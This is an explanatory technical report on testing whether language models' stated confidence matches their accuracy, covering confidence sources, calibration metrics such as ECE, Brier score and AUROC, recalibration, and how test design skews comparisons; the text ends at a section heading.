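# Testing whether AI confidence matches accuracy, and what benchmarks leave unmeasured about reliability

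## What it means to check a confidence statement

When language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks, they often indicate how sure they are. They may give a number ("90% confident"), use a phrase ("almost certainly"), or simply state without qualification that the job is done. Users rely on these signs to decide what to accept and what to check. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the system's accuracy, meaning how often it is right. Meteorologists were measuring the calibration of rain forecasts by the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now apply much the same methods to AI.

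The match between confidence and accuracy matters because some errors do more harm than others. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with low confidence may still be useful, since software can pass the question to a stronger model or to a person. High confidence in a wrong answer doesn't trigger this check.

### One answer and many

A single wrong answer can refute a claim of complete certainty, but any lower confidence figure has to be checked against a group of answers. If a system states with 90% confidence the year a bridge opened, and the year is wrong, the error does not refute the 90%, because a system that is right nine times in ten is also wrong once in ten. A correct answer would not have confirmed it either. Testing the figure means collecting a few hundred answers to which the system gave 90% and checking whether about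 nine in ten are right.

Put as a formula, a system is calibrated when

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Checking a confidence statement means comparing the stated confidence with the probability that an answer given at that confidence is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

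The formula doesn't require a "true" probability for any single answer. The statistician Dawid made this point about weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). One can check a forecaster's 30% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days, without knowing the real chance of rain on any one of them. The result does depend on which questions are counted. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and mostly underconfident on science questions. Calibration therefore describes a system on a particular set of questions, and good calibration on trivia is only weak evidence that the system will be well calibrated on legal questions.

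Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which a single confidence statement can be checked against an actual probability, which ordinary questions don't allow. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess falls within, say, five years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability.

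### Where the figure comes from

Researchers have developed dozens of ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) covers 27 of them and sorts them into three groups, based on whether the figure comes from what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to its text, or the agreement among its repeated answers.

The first kind, stated confidence, is the simplest to collect because researchers only have to ask for it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence together. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a separate step that gives the model the question again, along with its own full response, and asks for a number from 0 to 100. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option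 and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. If a model states its confidence in words, researchers have to convert them to numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, assigned each of five words a fifth of the scale and used the midpoint, so the top word counted as 0.9. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats hedging words as a separate signal from a stated percentage.

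Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model uses to generate text. The model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the possible answers are labelled A to D, the probability of "B" is the confidence in answer B. Longer answers need a formula to combine the probabilities of their tokens, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several in current use. The choice of formula can change the result a great deal. For example, if an answer has five tokens, each with probability 0.9, multiplying the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.59, while averaging them gives 0.9.

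Lin and colleagues made the more basic objection that token probabilities concern the wording of a claim, while a person's doubt concerns the claim itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model certain of the answer would still split its probability between the two phrasings, so each would look uncertain. Lettered options avoid this problem, as does a method that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Testers show the model its own proposed answer and ask whether it is true or false, then take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, use the name for a slightly different procedure. They worked without access to token probabilities,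 and their P(True) is a number that the model reports in a second step. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their commercial models, which leaves outside testers with stated confidence and the third source, sampling agreement.

To measure sampling agreement, a tester asks the same question several times, with the model set so that its answers can vary, and counts how many agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses ten answers per question; if the most common answer appears six times, the confidence is 0.6. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times. The tester also needs a rule for when two answers are the same, which can be as crude as matching the text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) explains that the correct answer is not used to calculate confidence, only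 to grade the answers afterwards. Agreement therefore measures how consistent a model is, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. When Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of their trivia questions, all three repeated the original mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested whether the three sources measure the same quantity in five small open models. They found that stated confidence had almost no correlation with either sampling agreement or a signal from the models' internal states (0.086, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the answers). The result may not hold for large models. Even so, a result about "the model's confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the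 testers used.

### Deciding which answers are right

Checking a confidence statement also requires marking the answers for accuracy. Most tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems take the same test. SimpleQA, a benchmark built by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question was kept only if their answers agreed. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

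Even with this care, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, and others ask about facts on which reputable sources disagree, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A flawless system would score about 97%, so the benchmark can't show whether a stated confidence of 99% is justified.

Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a correct and very confident answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Meyer and colleagues found such cases among 100 questions from TriviaQA, an older trivia benchmark. In one, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model correctly answered eight. After the researchers corrected the marking and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other, and both looked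 better calibrated. But they checked only the answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, so any wrong answers it had accepted stayed in, and the corrected figures may make the models look somewhat better than they are.

A test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. For four-option questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would favour the models that refuse most often on hard questions.

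### A hundred answers on a calibration plot

Once each answer has a confidence figure and a mark, the check is mostly counting. Suppose a system gives 100 answers on a test and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
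| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.04 |

Average confidence is (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.74. The system got 70 of 100 answers right, so it is overconfident by 0.04 overall. The gap was larger across the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, whose average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%.

A calibration plot shows errors that can cancel out in an average. It has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the most confident answers have a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.75, so their point is well below the diagonal. The middle point is on the diagonal, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.70. The least confident answers have a confidence of 0.5 and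 an accuracy of 0.60, so their point is above it. The points rise much less steeply than the diagonal, so the confidence figures exaggerate the difference between the system's better and worse answers. The overall gap is only 0.04 because underconfidence in the least confident answers partly offsets overconfidence in the most confident ones.

The strength of each point as evidence depends on how many answers it represents. If the answers were independent and each had a 0.9 chance of being right, a group of 40 would contain 30 or fewer right answers only about once in 200 tries, so the low point is real evidence against the system's 90% confidence. The high point is much weaker evidence, because a system that was right exactly half the time would get 12 or more out of 20 about one time in four. Guo and colleagues warn that the usual plot leaves out how many answers each point represents.

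Real confidence figures rarely take just three values, so testers group them into ranges, called bins, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and add an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1, the only confidence level that a single wrong answer can disprove.

### From rain forecasts to language models

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters might shape their forecasts to improve their scores. He proposed a score, based on squared errors, that gives them no reason to report anything but the probability they believe. He also compared the forecast chance of rain with the observed frequency for 85 forecasts, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. In 1977, Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts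 of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give such probabilities reliably.

Dawid then proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. The forecaster's faith in their own calibration is therefore no evidence for it, and someone has to check the record. The theorem covers any group of days the forecaster could have picked out before knowing the weather, but not groups picked by outcome. Likewise, people testing an AI may sort its answers by confidence but not by whether they were right.

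Guo and colleagues tested whether confidence matches accuracy in modern neural networks, the kind of program that language models are also built on. They compared a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one designed in 2016. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

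In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state a confidence with each answer to an arithmetic problem. The training target was the model's actual success rate on similar problems. As far as they knew, no earlier model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the probabilities large models assigned to answer options were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format, and that calibration improved with model size. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, but these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

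### Two meanings of reliability

The word "reliability" has two senses in these sources. Dawid notes that forecasters sometimes use it to mean calibration, as Murphy and Winkler do in their title, and Guo and colleagues call the calibration plot a reliability diagram. Engineers use it to mean dependable performance. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international standard under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

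From here on, this report uses "reliability" in the engineering sense, which includes calibration as one part. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) places calibration under predictability, and adds consistency from one run to the next, robustness when conditions change, and limits on the harm that a failure can do. A system that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but few people would call it reliable.

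## Calibration, discrimination and accuracy as separate properties

The system in the 100-answer example was right 70% of the time, but it was overconfident in its best answers and underconfident in its worst. Testers usually reduce a plot of such results to one or two numbers to compare systems in a table. The choice of number matters because a third property, discrimination, is involved besides accuracy and calibration. Discrimination is whether a system gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

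A system can be good at one of the three and poor at another. A system that reports 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate a right answer from a wrong one. A model that gives 20% confidence to all its right answers and 10% to all its wrong ones has perfect discrimination but is badly calibrated. High accuracy doesn't guarantee discrimination either. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested a 12-billion-parameter model that got 89% of a set of school science questions right, yet its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as a coin toss would.

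### Five scores on the same 100 answers

Call the confidence in answer i cᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are n answers. The simplest score is signed overconfidence:

overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

In the example this is the 0.04 found earlier, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling between groups. For each bin b, the tester takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignores its sign, and weights it by the number of answers n_b:

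ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, the weighted average gap is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. This average doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, or whether the gaps are among the confident answers that users are most likely to accept. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking instead at the largest gap, which here is 0.15.

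The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer given at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The example totals 21.8 over 100 answers, a score of 0.218. The logarithmic score, which machine-learning papers call negative log likelihood, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened (cᵢ if the answer was right, 1 − cᵢ if it was wrong). The example's logarithmic score is 0.645. Lower is better for both scores.

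AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example contains 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 824 pairs, and 732 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (824 + 366) / 2,100, or about 0.57. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every confidence figure would leave it unchanged.

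Ties complicate the evaluation of stated confidence because models use so few distinct numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one classification dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They measured the area under a curve that traces accuracy as the system rejects its least confident answers, a metric related to AUROC. With half the answers tied, the data don't determine the curve's shape between one confidence level and the next. Switching between two ways of drawing it moved sampling agreement from the best method in their comparison to the worst.

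### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the system reports r. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reported probability r does not affect the second term. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, because its expected value, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is lowest only when r = p.

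Squaring the distance between the reported confidence and the outcome gives a system reason to report its actual chance of being right. If the penalty were the plain distance, a system with a 0.7 chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do best to claim certainty.

The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most on confident errors. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. For a wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Language models often state 100% confidence, so a tester who wants a finite logarithmic score has to cap confidence below 1, and the result then depends partly on the cap.

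A system can do well on either score while choosing bad answers. If it deliberately answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence, it would get a perfect Brier score of 0. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version of this problem for calibration errors in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. A system choosing among several options can improve its score by changing which option it ranks first. They fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. Reporting accuracy next to any confidence score is a simpler precaution.

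### Taking the Brier score apart

Because the Brier score responds to calibration, discrimination and accuracy at once, a single value is hard to interpret. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. For a system that uses a limited set of confidence levels c_k, with n_k answers at each,

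Brier = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

calibration term = Σ_k (n_k/n)(accuracy_k − c_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k/n)(accuracy_k − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

In the example, 0.011 − 0.003 + 0.210 = 0.218.

The calibration term is a squared version of ECE, and zero is best. Murphy called it "reliability", in the forecasters' sense. Resolution measures how far the success rates at each confidence level lie from the overall success rate. It is subtracted from the score, and it is zero if the system does equally well at every level. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. It is greatest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 1.

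Siegert also derives the same three terms by comparing forecasts. In the example, replacing the confidence figures of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with the success rates observed at those levels, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60, lowers the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.207. This reduction of 0.011 is the calibration term. Replacing every figure with the overall accuracy, 0.70, gives a score of 0.210, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is 0.003, the difference between this score and the 0.207 obtained with the observed success rates.

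Ghosh and colleagues used the decomposition to explain why sampling agreement was a better signal than stated confidence in small open models, despite its higher ECE. They compared the two on 842 questions for which they had all their signals, after adjusting each signal on separate data. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions. Stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because, after adjustment, it stayed close to that figure, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type it never rose above 0.5. Sampling agreement required about ten times as much computation.

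The terms in that study don't quite add up to the Brier scores. For stated confidence, they sum to 0.172, while the Brier score is 0.171. Siegert explains that such gaps arise because the formulas assume every answer in a bin has the same confidence. When a bin holds a range of values, the formulas describe the bin averages instead.

Two systems can also have the same Brier score but different accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a score of 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on their 200 questions, although Gemini was right 83% of the time and Claude 76%. If each model had always stated its own accuracy as its confidence, its score would have equaled its uncertainty term, which is about 0.143 for Gemini and 0.182 for Claude. Claude's actual confidence figures therefore lowered its score by about 0.08, and Gemini's by about 0.04. Gemini still matched Claude's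 score because it answered more questions correctly.

### A forecaster that always says 0.70

A second system could give the same 100 answers but attach a confidence of 0.70 to every one. The last column of the table shows the first system with its confidence values corrected to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60.

| Score | Original figures | Always 0.70 | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
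| Overconfidence | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The constant forecaster beats the original system on ECE, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, even though its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. It wins on the two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, because the original system's resolution of 0.003 is too small to offset its calibration error of 0.011. The scores are a fair judgement of the original system's numbers as they stand, but not of the information behind them. The last column shows that the same ranking comes out ahead once the numbers are corrected.

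There are too few answers to tell whether the original system's confidence carries any information about which answers are right. If it carried none, the three groups would still differ a little by chance, and the measured resolution would average about 0.004, which is slightly higher than the observed 0.003.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Chidambaram and Ge tested the constant forecast on an image classifier with 85% accuracy. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 pictures and used that figure as its confidence on each of 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling, a standard correction. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, as several influential ones have, could have presented the constant forecast as the best method available. But the other scores worsened, with the logarithmic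 score rising from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. Part of that rise comes from their set-up, which scored the probabilities of all 1,000 possible labels and spread the leftover probability evenly over the 999 the classifier had not chosen.

Models can partly reproduce the constant forecast without anyone intending it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise.

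AUROC can detect an estimator that gives every answer the same confidence, but an estimator can have a high AUROC on a test of mixed difficulty without being able to recognise a particular mistake. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated estimator that is given the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. If models get a question right 90% of the time, it gives 0.9 to every answer to that question, including the wrong ones. Its ECE is perfect and its AUROC is 0.83. The paper describes such an estimator as uninformative in practice. That seems too harsh if a user is deciding which of many questions to check, since hard questions deserve more checking. It is right if a user has two conflicting answers to the same question, because the estimator would give both the same confidence.

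### Errors from bins and small samples

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the tester draws the bins. Errors within a bin can cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.35 and half have 0.65, but both groups have a true success rate of 0.5. The average confidence is also 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though every confidence score is off by 0.15.

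Narrower bins avoid this but make another problem worse. Each bin holds fewer answers, so its accuracy varies more by chance. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction raise it. If a perfectly calibrated system gave 40 answers at 0.9 confidence, 40 at 0.7 and 20 at 0.5, its ECE would average about 0.055 over many repetitions of the test, not zero. Much of the 0.08 in the example could therefore be noise.

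Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they could calculate. In one simulation they drew 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and it was smaller when each bin held the same number of answers. They recommend two estimators. The first subtracts an estimate of the bias, and the second uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They also used each score to pick a correction method for ten image classifiers. Picking with the standard ECE gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and picking with the second estimator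 did so for seven.

No number of bins suits every test. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many answers. Language models add a difficulty because their stated confidence levels cluster at a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 bins to 20 changed GPT-5.2's ECE on a standard multiple-choice test by about 13%. Most of its answers had confidence values such as 90, 95 and 100, so shifting the bin boundaries moved many answers at once.

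The noise also makes vague forecasters look better calibrated than precise ones. Lu and colleagues compare a system that reports the true probability of every answer with one that always reports 0.5, on questions where 0.5 is the average. The constant system puts all its answers into one bin, where chance errors average out. The truthful system spreads its answers over m bins, which makes its sampling error larger by a factor of roughly √m, or about three for ten bins. It can therefore easily look worse calibrated on a finite test, even though its probabilities are exactly right. In their experiments with image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration error and the quality of the predictions.

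They fix this by squaring the total error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value, as ECE does. The expected score then splits into a part that is zero for truthful reports and a part due to chance that no report can change, much as in the proof for the Brier score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) applies a similar idea with only two bins and averages over every possible position of the boundary between them.

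Kernel smoothing removes the boundaries altogether. Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced the version now in common use in *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). Their complaint about ECE is that it can jump. Suppose a system gives 0.5 to 100 answers and 50 are right, so that its ECE is 0. Nudge the right answers up to 0.501 and the wrong ones down to 0.499. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the ECE leaps to 0.499, although no user would notice the change. Smooth ECE spreads the error of each answer over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped weight K, and then adds up the size of the smoothed error along the scale:

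smECE = ∫₀¹ |(1/n) Σ K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

Errors in opposite directions at 0.499 and 0.501 now almost cancel, and the score barely changes. The width of the bell replaces bin width as the setting to choose. Błasiok and Nakkiran set it automatically, in proportion to the size of the error, and prove that the result tracks how far the confidence figures are from perfect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the width at 0.05 so that its results are comparable with older ones that used bins of that size, but this gives a weaker guarantee.

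The choice between binned and smoothed error can matter for published comparisons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues give binned errors of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but smoothed errors of 0.059 and 0.115. Smoothing doesn't help with the constant forecaster, though, whose smooth ECE in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment was 0.002, as low as its ordinary ECE.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

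If a system's errors are systematic, a developer can correct its confidence figures without retraining it, a process called recalibration. The developer collects some answers already marked right or wrong, fits a curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy, and applies the curve to new answers.

The two most common methods work on log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), where a confidence of 0.5 becomes zero. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which matches the accuracy of the most confident answers in the example. But 0.7 becomes 0.60, which is too low, and 0.5 can't change. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a constant b. Fitting it to the 100 answers gives a slope of about 0.29 and a constant of about 0.51, which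 turn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.76, 0.68 and 0.62. ECE drops from 0.08 to about 0.02, though the improvement would be smaller on new answers.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for the image and text classifiers of 2017, but it can fail for the stated confidence of weak language models. Shen points out that the method divides log-odds by a positive number, which never moves a confidence across 0.5. No temperature can therefore calibrate a model that always reports more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time. Gemma3-1B, a small model in Shen's study, was right on 25.5% of the science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature reduced the ECE to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

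Even then, the model's AUROC on those questions was 0.516. Both methods apply a strictly increasing curve (provided the Platt slope is positive), so they never change which of two figures is larger. The ranking within each of the 2,100 pairs in the example is therefore unchanged, and AUROC stays at 0.57. Similarly, Shen proves that for users who accept only answers above a threshold, recalibration changes where they should set the threshold but gives them no new trade-off between how many answers they accept and how many of those are wrong.

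Some recalibration methods can change how answers rank by confidence. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve, so answers on the same step become tied. In Shen's study, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five. Temperature scaling can reorder answers slightly when a developer applies it to the scores of several options at once, as Guo and colleagues did, because the result then depends on the options the model did not choose. Neither effect adds information about which answers are right, which would require a better signal or further training.

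*Pinocchio* (2026) presents a tool that estimates how likely another model's response is to be right. On subject areas missing from its training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.271. Platt scaling on only about 100 marked answers cut this to 0.050, but the tool still ranked right responses above wrong ones less reliably than it did on familiar subjects.

A correction must fit the system and the questions it is used on. Shen's best temperature for one model was 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no change, and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a correction for language-model predictions, which tend to be too close to 0.5. The researchers multiplied the log-odds by √3, a value taken from earlier work, without fitting it to their own data. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

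### Choosing a score for a decision

The calibration plot near 0.9 shows whether a system's "90%" can be taken at face value, and ECE summarizes the rest of the plot. Signed overconfidence shows whether to discount the system's claims in general. The Brier score is the best single measure for comparing two systems' probabilities on the same questions, and the logarithmic score suits cases where a confident error would be disastrous.

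For someone who can check only some of the answers, AUROC is a rough guide, and the error rate among the unchecked answers is a better one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) calls this selective prediction and treats it as a third question, separate from calibration and discrimination. In the 100-answer example, checking the 20 least confident answers leaves 22 errors among the other 80, a rate of 27.5% instead of 30%. Shen's largest model did somewhat better on the misconception questions, with an AUROC of 0.63. It would have answered 43.6% of the questions without referring them to a person, and it was wrong on 14.2% of those, compared with 21.5% of all questions.

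A user who knows how bad an uncaught error is relative to a check can compare the two systems more exactly. Suppose a check always catches an error, and an uncaught error is as bad as three checks. It then makes sense to accept an answer when its confidence is above 2/3. With the original figures, the user accepts the answers at 0.9 and 0.7 and checks the other 20. The 22 uncaught errors and 20 checks are together equivalent to 22 × 3 + 20 = 86 checks. With the constant 0.70, the user accepts everything, and the 30 uncaught errors are equivalent to 30 × 3 = 90 checks. The original system is therefore better for this user, and its miscalibration does no harm.

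If an error instead causes as much loss as eight checks, the threshold rises to 0.875. With the original confidence figures, the user accepts the 40 answers at 0.9, ten of which are wrong, and checks the other 60, for a total loss of 10 × 8 + 60 = 140. With the constant forecast, the user checks everything, for a loss of 100. Overconfidence in the top group now adds to the user's loss, but underconfidence in the bottom group still doesn't, because the user would check those answers at 0.6 as well as at 0.5. ECE counts both kinds of miscalibration. The Brier score in effect averages the losses over all possible thresholds, so the constant forecaster can score better even when the other system would serve a particular user better.

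## How the design of a test changes the calibration it reports

A calibration score depends on both the model and the test. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know whether the models had similar accuracy, how the testers obtained the confidence figures, which answers they excluded, and how they graded the rest. A difference in any of these can create or hide a gap between the scores.

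### Models with different accuracy

Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to every answer. On easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.05. On hard questions, where it is right 40% of the time, its ECE is 0.55 and its Brier score is 0.54. The same model looks calibrated on the easy set and badly overconfident on the hard one.

Accuracy has a similar effect when two models take the same test. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues consider two models that are equally confident when right (μ₁ on average) and equally confident when wrong (μ₀ on average), with the same spread of values around those averages. The models differ only in their accuracy, a. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

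ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

If two models both average 0.95 confidence on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, the one with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.31 and the one with 80% accuracy has an ECE of 0.13. The more accurate model scores much better only because it makes fewer mistakes.

Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), repeats the comparison in three ways. The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of them. The distribution-aligned view keeps every answer but reweights those of the more accurate model until its accuracy matches the other's. Lowering a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, for example, means counting each right answer 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice. The candidate-aligned view pools the two models' answers and collects each model's confidence in all of them.

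The researchers applied ACE to eight pairs of models, such as a small and a large version of one open model, or one model with and without extended reasoning. They compared each pair on five sets of questions using three sources of confidence, which gave 120 comparisons. In 72% of these, the model with the better ECE came out worse under at least one view, and in 10% it came out worse under all three. Such reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points, but above that level they did not become steadily more common as the gap grew.

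These reversals are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two of the views select or weight answers by whether they were right. Sorting by outcome, which Dawid's theorem does not cover, can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model always says 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while a second always says 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 0.8 and raises its ECE to 0.2, so it looks worse than the second. Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right and wrong answers would stay the same if its accuracy changed. This is false for a well-calibrated model, because its confidence falls when the questions get harder.

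The candidate-aligned view avoids this problem, but it measures how well a model judges a set of answers that includes another model's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default, which seems too strong given the example above. A user can still see from the original scores how far each model's confidence figures are from its success rate on that set of questions. But unless the models' accuracies are close, the scores are a poor basis for concluding that a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, is better at judging its own answers.

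### The prompt and the formula

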